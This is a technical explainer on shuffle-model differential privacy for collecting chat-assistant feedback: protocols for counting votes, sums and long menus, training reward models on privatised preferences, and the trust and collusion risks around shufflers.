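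Split-and-mix still reveals the exact total, which is not differentially private. Each device therefore adds a small random number to the score before splitting it. These numbers are drawn so that the sum of all n follows the discrete Laplace distribution, a whole-number version of the noise that a trusted party would add. For 100,000 users at ε = 1, only about a dozen devices add a nonzero number, and the developer doesn't know which.

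At δ = 10⁻⁶, these 100,000 users would each send seven 26-bit messages. The error in the sum is about 1.5, including rounding, compared with 1.4 in the central model. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁸ would take one more message per user and leave the error unchanged. The proof requires at least four messages per user, no matter how many users there are.

Balle and colleagues tested their protocols on the ages of 32,561 people in US census data, at ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². They scaled the ages to lie between 0 and 1 and ran each protocol 20 times. The next table shows their results, converted from errors in the average to errors in the sum.

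| | Messages per user | Average error in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | 1 | 139 |
| Shuffled, one message | 1 | 22 |
| Shuffled, digits | 2 | 15 |
| Shuffled, digits | 3 | 17 |
| Shuffled, split-and-mix | 9 by the formula | 0.24 |
| Central model | – | 1.1 |

Adding the third digit made the result slightly worse, but with numerically optimised settings the errors fell to 13 for two messages and 12 for three. The split-and-mix result looks too good. Noise of the size Balle and colleagues' protocol prescribes should give an average error of about 1, even if discrete noise suits this kind of data, as they suggest. The test is better evidence of the gap between one message and several than of an advantage over the central model.

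*Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy* (2025) combines split-and-mix with other noise distributions that reduce the error when ε is large. At ε = 1 or below, they can improve little on Laplace noise, which is already within 5% of the best possible error, according to *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model*.

### Noise that cancels out

The same paper, by Ghazi and co-authors, brings the average number of messages close to one. For a yes-or-no vote, the protocol works as follows:

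1. A device sends +1 if its user voted yes and nothing if the user voted no.
2. A few devices also send noise messages of +1 or −1. Their total across all users has the discrete Laplace distribution.
3. A few devices send extra pairs of one +1 and one −1.
4. The developer adds up all the messages.

The pairs cancel out in the total, but privacy depends on them. Without them, the developer could count the −1s to learn exactly how much negative noise the devices had added, then remove it. The remaining noise could only increase the count, which would not be enough to hide a vote.

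For 100,000 users at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formulas in the proof give about 4,400 noise messages in total, or one for every 23 users. The error is 1.5 votes. The single-message protocol has an error of 14 votes under its own formula and 6.5 under the numerical bound. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) still describes this kind of protocol, with two-bit messages, as the state of the art for counting.

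Star ratings need more kinds of cancelling noise. If a device sends the number 4, the developer can count the 4s, and the extra pairs don't disguise that count. Devices therefore also send sets that sum to zero, such as +4, −2, −2 or +3, −2, −1. The developer then sees noisy counts of 4s, 3s and 2s but still gets an accurate total.

The expected number of messages per user approaches one as the number of users grows, but it can be much higher at realistic sizes. For five-star ratings, the formulas give about 11 extra messages per user with 100,000 users and about 0.1 with 10 million. For a slider with 500 levels and 100,000 users, they give tens of thousands. The paper calls the settings from these formulas impractical and finds better ones by numerical search, which removes as much as 40% to 80% of the messages when there are few levels but helps little when there are many.

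Using fewer levels saves messages but adds rounding error. In a test on 67 million household rents from the 1940 US census, Ghazi and co-authors used at most 200 levels, which they considered the finest natural scale for whole-dollar rents below $400. Even then, rounding caused most of the error, and all the shuffled protocols were much less accurate than the central model. For 100,000 users giving feedback on a fine slider, split-and-mix is the better choice.

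### Privacy without δ

When δ = 0, shuffling gains nothing if each user sends one message, but it does help if each sends several. *Pure Differentially Private Summation from Anonymous Messages* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2020) gives a protocol that counts votes with an error that doesn't grow with the number of users.

Each device sends an odd number d of bits, where d is of order log n. If d is 5, a yes voter's device usually sends three ones and two zeros, and a no voter's device usually sends two ones and three zeros. Occasionally, a device instead draws the number of ones from a Laplace-like distribution over the values from 0 to d. The developer adds up the ones, subtracts half the total number of bits and adds n/2.

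With δ = 0, changing one person's vote must not make any possible outcome impossible. Adding independent noise messages to a truthful one would break this rule, because the highest or lowest possible count would shift by one if Ana changed her vote. In the protocol of Ghazi and colleagues, a device that draws its number of ones at random sends no separate truthful message, and every total from 0 to dn remains possible however Ana votes.

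For slider scores, the devices write each score in binary and run the voting protocol once for each digit. Most of the privacy budget goes to the first digits, where errors matter most. The error again stays constant as the number of users n grows, but each user sends on the order of log³ n messages.

With δ = 0, a shorter protocol may exist, but Ghazi and colleagues proved that any protocol that clearly improves on the local model's √n error needs at least on the order of √(log n) bits per user. With a positive δ, one bit each is enough for any number of users.

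### Long menus

Balcer and Cheu extended their vote-counting protocol to menus by running it once for every option. Each device sends the label of its user's choice and, for each option, almost always sends one extra copy of that option's label. If nobody chose an option, its label can appear at most n times, once per user, and the developer reports a count of zero. A long menu therefore doesn't produce false complaints, and the largest error doesn't depend on the number of options. But each user sends about one message per option, or about a million for a menu of a million options. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, options with fewer than about 700 supporters are also usually reported as zero.

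Ghazi and colleagues avoid the huge number of messages with a Hadamard code. The code gives each option half the positions on a long list, and any two options share exactly half of their positions. With four positions, for example, three options could have positions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4.

A device picks about log n random positions from its option's half of the list and sends them together as one message. It also sends noise messages with positions drawn from the whole list. To estimate an option's count, the developer counts the messages whose positions all lie in that option's half. With 17 positions per message, a message from a user who chose something else has a 1 in 131,072 chance of being counted for this option by mistake.

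The error and the amount of data per user grow only with powers of log n and log B, but in practice the number of noise messages is large. When Luo and colleagues ran this protocol on website addresses with 100,000 users, 16.8 million options, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, each user had to send 830 messages.

Their own protocol for long menus is a form of local hashing. Each device uses a rule to sort the options into groups, then reports the rule and the group containing its true option. A device may also send random rule-and-group pairs as noise. The developer counts the messages whose group includes a given option, then subtracts the matches expected from chance and noise. More groups mean fewer chance matches, but each group needs its own noise messages.

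| Protocol in the test by Luo and colleagues | Messages per user | 95% of errors are below | Time to estimate all counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard code | 830 | 49 | 6.6 hours |
| Hashing, about 6,000 groups | 9.5 | 22 | 71 seconds |
| Hashing, about 22 groups | 1.06 | 164 | 17 minutes |

With 10 million users, the last version needed only 1.03 messages per user, and its error rose to 247. Its advantage is that its error grows more slowly than that of single-message protocols, which grows like n^(1/4). At 100,000 users, however, 1.06 messages per user are too few to help. Single-message local hashing had an error of 37 for rare options, so about 95% of its errors would be below 73, although that result used a less strict δ of 10⁻⁶.

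A better compromise sends somewhat more noise. Suppose the developer uses 100 noise messages per group, which is more than a numerical calculation requires at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If each user sends r noise messages on average, there can be rn/100 groups, and the error in a count is about

√(100 · (1 + 1/r)).

For 100,000 users and a million options, this gives:

| Average messages per user | Error, rare option | Error, option that 10% chose |
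|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 (local hashing) | 37 | 79 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 32 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Central model | 2.8 | 2.8 |

An average of 0.1 extra messages per user cuts the error for popular options by more than half. For rare options, one extra message per user achieves most of the possible reduction in error.

The developer doesn't need a menu if users type short answers. In Luo and colleagues' protocol, devices report only the first part of their users' answers, up to a randomly chosen length, and the developer builds up the common answers by extending only the common beginnings. In a test with 10 million users and 2⁴⁸ possible answers, the protocol found every answer that at least 1% of users gave. It took 41 seconds and an average of 0.21 messages per user, since most devices sent nothing. Estimating how common each answer is takes about one more message per user.

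### What the extra messages are worth

For votes, sums and menus, most of the accuracy loss in single-message protocols comes from requiring every user to send exactly one message. The developer can recover most of that accuracy with a few extra messages per user, and for votes, with far less than one extra message per user on average. For tick-all-that-apply lists, by contrast, sending m messages per user can reduce the number of users needed by at most a factor of about m.

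How many users this saves depends on whether the developer wants to measure only the respondents or the whole user base. To estimate the respondents' average slider score to within 0.001, the developer needs about 1,500 users with split-and-mix instead of 32,000. Estimating the average across the whole user base still takes 83,000 users, down from 97,000. For votes and star ratings, the savings across the whole user base are even smaller, since privacy added only a few percent to the number of users needed.

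Extra messages reduce the number of users needed by more when the menu of options is long. If 10% of the user base would choose an option, estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 92,000 users sending two messages each on average, compared with 143,000 using the single-message bit list. If one user in a thousand has a complaint, estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes 450,000 users with single-message hashing, and extra messages reduce this to about 200,000.

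The messages are short. A vote takes two bits, and Luo and colleagues' hashing protocol used about 19 bytes per user even with 2⁴⁸ options. Encrypting and anonymising each message can take more resources than sending the data. If each user sends seven messages, the shuffler has seven times as many to process, which is why the researchers try to bring the average down to one.

Users also lose some protection if the shuffler fails. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that the randomizers in some multi-message protocols provide no local privacy. In Luo and colleagues' protocol for short menus, anyone who intercepts the messages from Ana's device usually sees a single message containing her real answer.

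### More rounds instead of more messages

A second round can sometimes replace extra messages. The protocol of Beimel and colleagues uses two rounds, with one message per user in each, to recover a shared string at a negligible δ. No single-round protocol with a fixed number of messages per user can do this for strings of every length.

A second round requires devices to be online twice and can't start until the first has finished. Votes, ratings and menus don't need a second round, because one round with a few messages already comes close to the central model. According to Su and colleagues, one round is even enough to compute any function securely in the multi-message shuffled model.

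## Can feedback collected this way train a model?

A developer can train a model on shuffled feedback in two ways. Users can vote on pairs of answers that the developer has chosen, and the developer uses the totals to train a reward model, whose scores guide the assistant's training. Or each user's device can calculate how the model's parameters should change to suit that user, and the developer adds up these updates. One message per user is enough for votes if a couple of thousand users judge each pair. It is nearly enough for updates only when ε is tiny, so the developer has to collect updates over many rounds.

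### From votes to scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score r and assumes that a user prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, 50% of users are expected to prefer each one. If 60% of users prefer A, its score is higher than the other answer's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model computes scores from the text of the answers, and training adjusts its parameters until the differences in score fit the votes. It can then score answers that nobody has voted on.

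Random votes pull every share towards one half, which distorts the scores, as *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (2024) points out. In the local model at ε = 1, a true share of 60% becomes about 54.6% of the messages, and the score difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.19. The developer can correct the share before training, as with any count of randomised votes, or train the reward model to predict the noisy votes by including the chance of a flip in the predicted probability.

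### A thousand pairs with 2,000 voters each

Suppose the developer writes 1,000 prompts, generates two answers to each, and assigns one pair to each of two million users. Each user's device sends the pair's number and a randomised vote. The shuffler mixes all the messages, and the developer sorts them by pair. Since the developer knows which pair Ana judged, only the other voters on that pair can hide her vote. The n in the formula for γ is therefore 2,000, the number of users assigned to each pair, rather than two million.

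At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 406 of the 2,000 voters must send a random vote. The next table shows the errors, in percentage points, for a pair that splits users evenly.

| | Random votes | Privacy error | Sampling error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | none | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Shuffled model, formula for γ | 20% | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Shuffled model, numerical bound | about 4% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
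| Local model | 54% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

By the formula, about 2,750 voters per pair would give the same accuracy as 2,000 voters without privacy. The local model would need about 9,400 voters.

The formula requires those 406 random votes no matter how few people judge a pair. Below about 750 voters per pair, that is more random votes than the local model requires, so the developer might as well use the local model's randomizer. With about 400 voters, every vote would be random and the developer would learn nothing. The numerical bound would lower the 750-voter threshold considerably.

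This favours a small number of pairs with many voters each, whereas preference datasets usually have many pairs with one judgement each. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues contains about 161,000 comparisons, and getting 2,000 votes on each would take about 322 million users. A reward model may learn less about new prompts from accurate vote shares for 1,000 pairs than from single noisy votes on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

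Hiding which pair a user judged would be only slightly harder. If devices randomised the pair number together with the vote, there would be 2,000 possible messages and two million users, and the formula would again give 20%. But the developer must still know the text of every pair. If users judged answers in their own conversations, each pair would have a single voter, and the prompt could identify that person.

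### How well do models learn from private votes?

Research on private preference learning has mostly used the local and central models. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) studied how accurately a developer can estimate Bradley-Terry scores while protecting each labeller's choice. This guarantee, called label privacy, treats the prompt and both answers as public.

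Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, analysed the whole path from locally randomised votes to a trained assistant. They found that n randomised votes are worth about

((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² · n

exact votes. At ε = 1, this is 21% of n. The gap between the trained model and the best achievable one shrinks in inverse proportion to this number, and Wu and colleagues proved that for ε up to 1 no locally private method can improve on that rate. (They measure the gap on an objective that also penalises the assistant for moving far from its starting point.)

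They tested their method on a one-billion-parameter language model, using 38,821 comparisons. The table gives the win rates they measured and the number of exact votes that the formula implies.

| | Equivalent exact votes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before preference training | – | 53.8% |
| ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| Direct preference optimization, no privacy | 38,821 | 70.4% |

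At ε = 0.1, the votes had no visible benefit, which is unsurprising if they were worth only 97 exact ones. The gap between 60.7% and 70.4% is harder to interpret because the last row uses a different training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues didn't report a run of their own method without privacy, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the noise.

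*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by using DPO throughout. The researchers trained three models of about three billion parameters on the 161,000 comparisons and measured how often each model learned to favour the answer people had preferred. Without privacy, the models scored between 62.5% and 66.2%. With the paper's method at ε = 1, they scored between 59.8% and 64.9%, a loss of 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points for each model. Randomised response without correction for the flips did worse, at 58.8% to 62.7%. Most of these results come from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

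In the method of Jiang and colleagues, the developer holds the real votes and adds the randomness during training, but their formulas would also work with votes that users' devices had already randomised. Each comparison has only two possible training steps, one towards each answer, and both are larger than usual by a fixed amount. The user's real preference affects only which step is more likely. The device could therefore randomly flip the vote before sending it, and the developer could take the same step without seeing the real vote.

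Randomising votes before collection would also protect them at every stage of training, because the developer would never receive the real ones. Developers often begin by training the assistant to imitate the preferred answers, and if they use the real votes to choose those answers, noise added later doesn't protect the votes. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by training on both answers equally at this stage.

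### Noise in the votes or in the parameters

The usual way to train a model privately is DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can affect a training step and then adds noise to every parameter. When Jiang and colleagues trained one of their models this way at ε = 16, a very weak guarantee, it scored 55%, compared with 64% without privacy. The same model scored 63.6% at ε = 1 when noise was added only to the preferences. Hiding a vote takes far less noise because it is a single bit, while DP-SGD has to hide the vote's effect on three billion parameters.

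DP-SGD, however, protects more than the vote. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) describe a 35-year-old software engineer with early-onset Parkinson's disease whose prompt asks about changing medication. Hiding whether this person liked the answer would be little help if the prompt leaked. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record, but add noise only while training the reward model. The assistant then learns from the private reward model with no further loss of privacy. On Anthropic's dataset, they report better results than earlier methods with the same kind of protection. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead generates artificial comparisons from real ones under differential privacy, which developers can use with any training method.

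*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to training on totals. It took 94 questions from the World Values Survey, reworded each one 20 times, and trained models to predict the respondents' median answer. Randomising the medians gave lower errors than DP-SGD at most privacy levels, but the errors came close to those without privacy mainly when ε was around 10 or higher. At ε = 9, randomisation would be expected to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels, so results at such high ε are weak evidence about training with strong privacy. The guarantee also covers one training label at a time, so if each of the 20 rewordings gets its own random label, as the formulas imply, the guarantee for the underlying answer weakens to 20ε.

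### Has anyone trained a reward model on shuffled votes?

No published work appears to have trained a reward model or a language model on shuffled preferences. *Distributed Differentially Private Ranking Aggregation* (2022) comes closest, using a shuffler to combine people's rankings into one. Two other papers apply shuffling to systems that learn from numerical rewards rather than from users' comparisons of two answers. In *Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits in the Shuffle Model* (2021), a system learns which of several options works best, and each user sends one reward bit mixed with random bits. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Shuffle Differential Privacy* (2024) extends the approach to reinforcement learning more generally.

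The conclusion that shuffled votes can train a reward model is therefore an inference. However, the privacy guarantee for the shuffled messages certainly covers any model trained on them.

Accuracy is less certain. With 2,000 voters per pair, devices flip about 10% of votes, the same as in a local model with ε₀ = 2.2. Wu and colleagues' training method works with any known flip rate below one half. By their formula, two million votes with this flip rate would be equivalent to about 1.3 million exact ones, compared with about 430,000 in the local model at ε = 1. But their analysis assumes that every vote comes with a newly drawn prompt and pair of answers. A developer would have to test whether 1.3 million votes on only 1,000 pairs train a better reward model than 430,000 votes on different pairs.

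### Model updates in one message

If the conversation is sensitive, the user's device can keep it and send only a model update, which is a vector of d numbers. The developer caps the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 1 to limit each user's influence. The developer wants to compute the sum of all users' vectors.

Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model*, determined how accurate this sum can be. They add up the squared errors in all d numbers. With one shuffled message per user and a constant ε, the best possible total is of order

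d · n^(d/(d+2)).

For d = 1, the error grows as n^(1/3), as it does for the slider. As d grows, the exponent approaches 1, and the error approaches the local model's d·n. Leaving out constants, the error is smaller than the local model's by a factor of n^(2/(d+2)). For 100,000 users, this factor is about 2,200 when d = 1, but only 6.8 when d = 10 and 1.02 when d = 1,000.

The protocol of Asi and colleagues shows why. As with the slider, each device rounds its numbers to a fixed set of levels and sometimes sends a random message instead. The random messages have to cover every possible message, and with r + 1 levels for each of d numbers, there are (r + 1)^d possible messages. Even with two levels, nine numbers give 512. At about 203 random messages for each, the developer would need about 104,000 random messages, which is more than 100,000 users can send at one message each.

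Their proof that no single-message protocol can do better extends the argument used for sliders from intervals to d-dimensional cubes. The number of cubes grows exponentially with d, so the developer can't make them small without causing too many stray messages.

### Model updates in many messages

With many messages per user, the squared error falls to order d/ε², ignoring logarithms, which matches the central model. For moderate d, Asi and colleagues get this by running a separate sum for each number:

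1. Each device applies a fixed transformation that turns its d numbers into 2d numbers, none of them larger than a constant divided by √d. This spreads out the vector in case most of its length is in a few numbers.
2. The device sends each of the 2d numbers through the summation protocol with cancelling noise by Ghazi and co-authors, labelling every message with its position.
3. The developer adds up the messages for each position and reverses the transformation.

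Splitting the privacy budget among 2d sums increases the noise in each sum by a factor of about √d. The spreading step offsets this by shrinking the numbers by the same factor.

Each user sends on the order of d messages this way, but about nε² are enough when d is larger than that. At ε = 1 and with 100,000 users, an update to 1,000 parameters takes on the order of 1,000 messages per user, or 100 million in total. An update to a million parameters takes on the order of 100,000 per user, or 10 billion in total.

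Asi and colleagues also proved that a protocol can't be both accurate and private with far fewer messages. Suppose each user sends k messages and the protocol adds them all together. An attacker can list the sum of every possible set of k messages. One of these sets is Ana's, and if the protocol is accurate, its sum must be close to her vector. But there are at least 2^d clearly different vectors she could have had. If the attacker's list is much shorter than that, finding a particular vector on it is strong evidence that the vector is hers, which breaks the privacy guarantee. For the list to be long enough, k must be at least of order d/log n. For 1,000 parameters and 100,000 users, the constants in the proof give a minimum of roughly 55 messages per user. The result also covers protocols that process the messages in other ways, as long as their estimates are right on average.

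### When one message per round is enough

As with slider scores, Takagi and Liew's near-match between one message and the central model holds only for very strict privacy. It covers ε between roughly 1/√n and √(log n/n), which is 0.003 to 0.011 for 100,000 users. At ε = 1/√n, the central model's squared error of d/ε² equals d·n, about the same as the local model's at ε = 1. One message comes close to the central model in this range because the central model has become much less accurate. The message count of Asi and colleagues is consistent with this, since nε² falls to 1 at ε = 1/√n.

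For a long vector, relaxing ε from 0.003 to 1 hardly improves the single-message protocol, but it reduces the central model's squared error by a factor of about 100,000. A developer with a budget of ε = 1 should therefore not use it all on a single round in which each user sends one message.

The developer learns almost nothing from a single round at such a small ε. In one of Takagi and Liew's numerical comparisons, with 1,000 users, the error in each coordinate of the average was 3.16, although no user's vector was longer than 1. Such rounds are useful only in large numbers. For the central Gaussian mechanism, averaging T rounds, each with √T times as much noise, gives the same privacy and error as one round with the original noise.

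Training needs many rounds because each update changes the model that the next one starts from. Over 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.006, the total is ε = 6 under the basic rule for adding up guarantees, or about 1 under advanced composition. The slack δ also adds up, and 1,000 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁶ would total more than 10⁻³. That is far too much for 100,000 users, so each round needs a δ of about 10⁻⁹.

Takagi and Liew expect many rounds of shuffled messages to combine almost as well as rounds of the Gaussian mechanism, but they leave the proof to future work. Suppose they are right, and 100,000 users take part in 1,000 rounds with a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One message per round would then give about twice the central model's error for a long vector, according to their error formula. More rounds, each with more noise, would slowly narrow this gap.

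Long vectors would also be a problem for a trusted party. With the same total budget, the party would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 270 to every parameter in each of the 1,000 rounds. For 1,000 parameters, the noise vector would have a length of about 8,400, compared with at most 100,000 for the sum of the users' updates. For a million parameters, its length would be about 270,000, which is longer than the sum could be in any single round. Developers therefore have good reason to train only a small part of the model this way, such as the last layer of a reward model.

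### Protecting a person who votes often

All the vote calculations assumed one vote per person, but people who use a chat assistant every day may rate hundreds of answers. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) treats protecting one comparison and protecting everything a person contributes as separate guarantees, each with its own best achievable accuracy. The difference matters most when a person's votes are related. If Ana's votes on fifty political answers all reflect the same opinion, each noisy vote reveals a little about it.

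In the local model, collecting more ratings from each person can leave the developer with less information. To protect a person who gives m ratings with a total guarantee of ε, the basic rule allows each rating only ε/m. By Wu and colleagues' formula, one rating at ε = 1 is worth 0.21 exact votes, while ten ratings at ε = 0.1 each are worth 0.025 in total. The developer would learn over eight times as much if each device picked one of the ten at random and sent only that.

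Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved an error bound for randomised response that grows like √m when m, the number of ratings per user, is large. They designed an alternative whose error bound shrinks like 1/√m. It averages the training signal from each user's ratings, discards users whose averages are far from everyone else's, and adds noise to the rest. Averages over many ratings vary less between users, so less noise is needed to hide any one user's average. But the developer has to see every user's ratings, so this is a central-model method.

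Zhang and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each gave 50 ratings. At ε = 8, summaries from one of their trained models beat the starting model's 63% of the time. At ε = 3, they won only 39% of the time, so the private training made the model worse.

In the shuffled model, collecting a few votes per person can be worthwhile. If each of the two million users votes on m different pairs, every pair gets m times as many voters, but each vote has only 1/m of the privacy budget, and the number of random votes needed per pair grows like m². The developer learns most when about a third of all votes are random. With the formula for γ, a second vote per user reduces the total error only from 1.40 to 1.38 percentage points, and a third raises it to 1.9. With the numerical bound, the best number is around seven or eight votes per user, which would roughly halve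 the error. Advanced composition doesn't help here because, at a slack of 10⁻⁶, it improves on the basic rule only for more than about 28 votes.

Privacy losses from votes given at different times add up in the same way, so one vote a month at ε = 1 comes to ε = 12 for the year. Training repeatedly on the same votes does not increase ε if each device randomised its vote once before sending it. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, ε grows with every pass through the data because the developer starts from the real votes and draws new randomness each time.

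Limiting a person's total ε requires limiting how often they contribute. The developer can't enforce the contribution limit from the shuffled messages because they don't show who sent them, so the user's device or the shuffler has to keep count.

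## Whom do users trust instead of the developer, and what can go wrong?

Counting each person's votes is one of several jobs that the shuffled model moves from the developer to someone else. Privacy proofs, such as that of Balle and colleagues, assume that these jobs are done properly. In practice, users have to trust that the shuffler doesn't help the developer trace messages, that their own software randomises as promised, and that enough other people's devices do the same.

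### How shufflers keep names and answers apart

A shuffler can shuffle users' messages without reading them. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* describes the usual design, in which each device encrypts its randomised message with a key the developer publishes. The shuffler can see who sent each message but can't decrypt it. It forwards the messages in random order without the senders' identities, so the developer can decrypt them all but can't tell who sent which.

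A mix network divides the shuffling among several servers, ideally run by organisations with no reason to cooperate. Each device wraps its message in one layer of encryption per server. Each server removes a layer, shuffles the messages and passes them on. One honest server is enough to break the link between Ana and her vote, as long as other people's votes go through it alongside hers. If an attacker running the first server replaced everyone else's votes with its own, the honest server would mix Ana's vote only with votes the attacker already knew.

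Bittau and colleagues at Google used secure hardware. The shuffler runs in a sealed area of a processor, such as Intel's SGX, which encrypts its memory and gives users' devices a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The developer can then own the machine, and users trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a separate organisation. But the machine's operator may be able to watch which memory locations the program reads and writes, and use the pattern to reconstruct the shuffle. The program therefore has to access memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on anyone's data.

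With these precautions, Murakami and colleagues estimate that their protected shuffler would need at most 16 hours for 100 million users and 100 million possible answers. An ordinary central-model count inside the same hardware would take about 270 days, because the program would have to access every counter for every user. For small problems, with up to about 1,000 users and 1,000 possible answers, the central count is at least as fast. Judging by how the two running times grow, the same should hold for 100,000 users and ten possible answers, in which case a developer with secure hardware has little reason to shuffle.

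A third design uses a relay, which forwards encrypted messages without passing on the senders' network addresses. Since the relay hides who is voting, the design also needs a way to stop people from voting twice. Asi and colleagues mention anonymous tokens, such as those of Privacy Pass. A server issues each account a limited number of tokens, in a form that it can't recognise later, and every vote must come with an unused token. The relay also has to collect messages into large batches and mix them, since forwarding each one immediately would preserve their order.

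### What is left if the shuffler colludes

If the shuffler shows the developer who sent each message, Ana has only the protection her own device gave her. *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020) and *Privacy Enhancement via Dummy Points in the Shuffle Model* (2020) both treat this local guarantee as what remains when the shuffler and developer collude.

In the yes-or-no vote with 100,000 users, about 99.8% of messages are truthful, which gives a local ε of about 6.2. This local protection weakens as the number of users grows, because each device adds less randomness. In the next table, the developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana disliked an answer, then receives a dislike vote from her. The table uses the formula for γ with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

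| Users | Truthful messages | Local ε | Developer's confidence after collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 6.2 | 83% |
| 10 million | 99.998% | 10.8 | 99.8% |

Better mathematics makes this worse. Under the numerical bound, which allows fewer random answers, the local ε for 100,000 users rises to about 7.8.

A developer who wants to know what the whole user base thinks can add more randomness than the formula requires. With a local ε of 3, the privacy error for 100,000 users is about 74 votes. Combined with the sampling error of 158, the total error is 175 votes, about 10% more than without privacy. The guarantee after shuffling improves to about ε = 0.2, and collusion would raise the developer's confidence from 1% to 17% rather than 83%.

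Some multi-message protocols give users almost no privacy if the shuffler colludes with the developer. In split-and-mix, for example, the shuffler can add up the shares from one user's device and recover that user's score. The added noise rarely hides the score, because so few devices add any.

The vote-counting protocol with cancelling noise has a different weakness, because the shuffler can learn about a user's vote without the developer's help. A yes voter's device sends a message and a no voter's device sends nothing, apart from roughly one noise message for every 23 users. Encryption hides what a message contains but not whether a particular user sent one. Murakami and colleagues point to published attacks of this kind on protocols whose messages vary in number or length. Devices can prevent this by all sending the same number of equally long messages, adding blanks that the developer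 discards, but the extra messages undo much of the protocol's reduction in traffic.

### The software on the device, and everybody else's

The chat company usually writes the app that randomises its users' votes. Nobody can tell from Ana's one message whether the app randomised her vote or just sent the true one. With the settings for 100,000 users, an auditor would have to run the randomiser about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false vote. The company could still send Ana a different version from the one audited. Published source code helps if users can check that it matches the app on their devices. Letting the operating system do the randomisation also helps.

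Ana's privacy also depends on other users' coin flips. *Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy* points out that the developer may collude with some users, or control their accounts, and subtract their messages from the shuffled set. In an example from Murakami and colleagues with 600,000 users and δ = 10⁻¹², collusion by 10% of users weakens the guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 7.2.

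Most of that jump probably comes from the formula, not from anything the developer learns. The amplification formula they use gives only the local guarantee when the honest crowd is too small for the formula to apply, even if that crowd still hides Ana well. For a yes-or-no vote, losing a tenth of the random answers should raise ε by about 5%, for example from 0.9 to 0.95 by Balle and colleagues' formula. Losing half would raise it by about 41%.

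The developer can plan for this, but has to guess how many accounts are honest. Murakami and colleagues cite estimates that 11% to 20% of accounts on X are fake, and as many as 43% during elections. They note that allowing for 50% fake accounts can quadruple the squared error. The increase is smaller for the yes-or-no vote, where allowing for 50,000 dishonest users out of 100,000 doubles the number of coin flips and raises the error from 14 votes to 20.

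Honest users who drop out weaken privacy in the same way, by leaving fewer messages to hide each remaining user's. In a single-message protocol, they do no other harm, but in split-and-mix they can also corrupt the total. If Ana's phone loses its connection after sending six of its seven shares, the total is wrong by a random amount because the missing share is a random number. The shuffler therefore has to check that each device's set is complete before mixing it with the rest.

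### What a message gives away

The developer runs the chat service and so knows when Ana was using it. If a thumbs-down arrives a second after her conversation ends, the developer can tell the vote is hers even without her name. To hide the timing, devices can wait a random time before sending, and the shuffler can hold messages until it has a large batch. The number of users in the privacy formulas is then the number in one batch. At 1,000 votes an hour, a batch of 100,000 takes more than four days to fill. A developer who wants hourly results has to use the settings for 1,000 users, which make 41% of the answers random.

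Taking part can itself reveal information about a user. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols* notes that existing shuffled protocols protect a person's answer but not whether the person is in the dataset, since the shuffler knows how many users there are. If the app shows its menu of complaints only to people who pressed thumbs-down, the shuffler learns that Ana was dissatisfied as soon as she replies. To prevent this, every device would have to send a message, with "no complaint" as one of the options.

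Free text is harder to protect. Shuffling does not protect the writer of a comment that mentions their employer and an upcoming operation. Randomisation can't easily help either, because no other device would produce the same comment by chance. The same problem arises when the app attaches details such as its version, the language and the country to a vote, because the combination may be unique to one person even if each detail is common.

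Developers can avoid this by turning text into a choice from a fixed list before it leaves the device, or by collecting only phrases that many people use. The threshold in Bittau and colleagues' shuffler does the second. Both methods lose unusual comments, which may be the most informative.

### False feedback

People who want to steer the model can send false feedback. If 1,000 fake accounts join 100,000 real users and all report a complaint that 10% of the real users have, the complaint's share rises to about 10.9%. No privacy technique prevents this, and anonymity makes it harder to notice because the developer can't look for accounts that always vote the same way.

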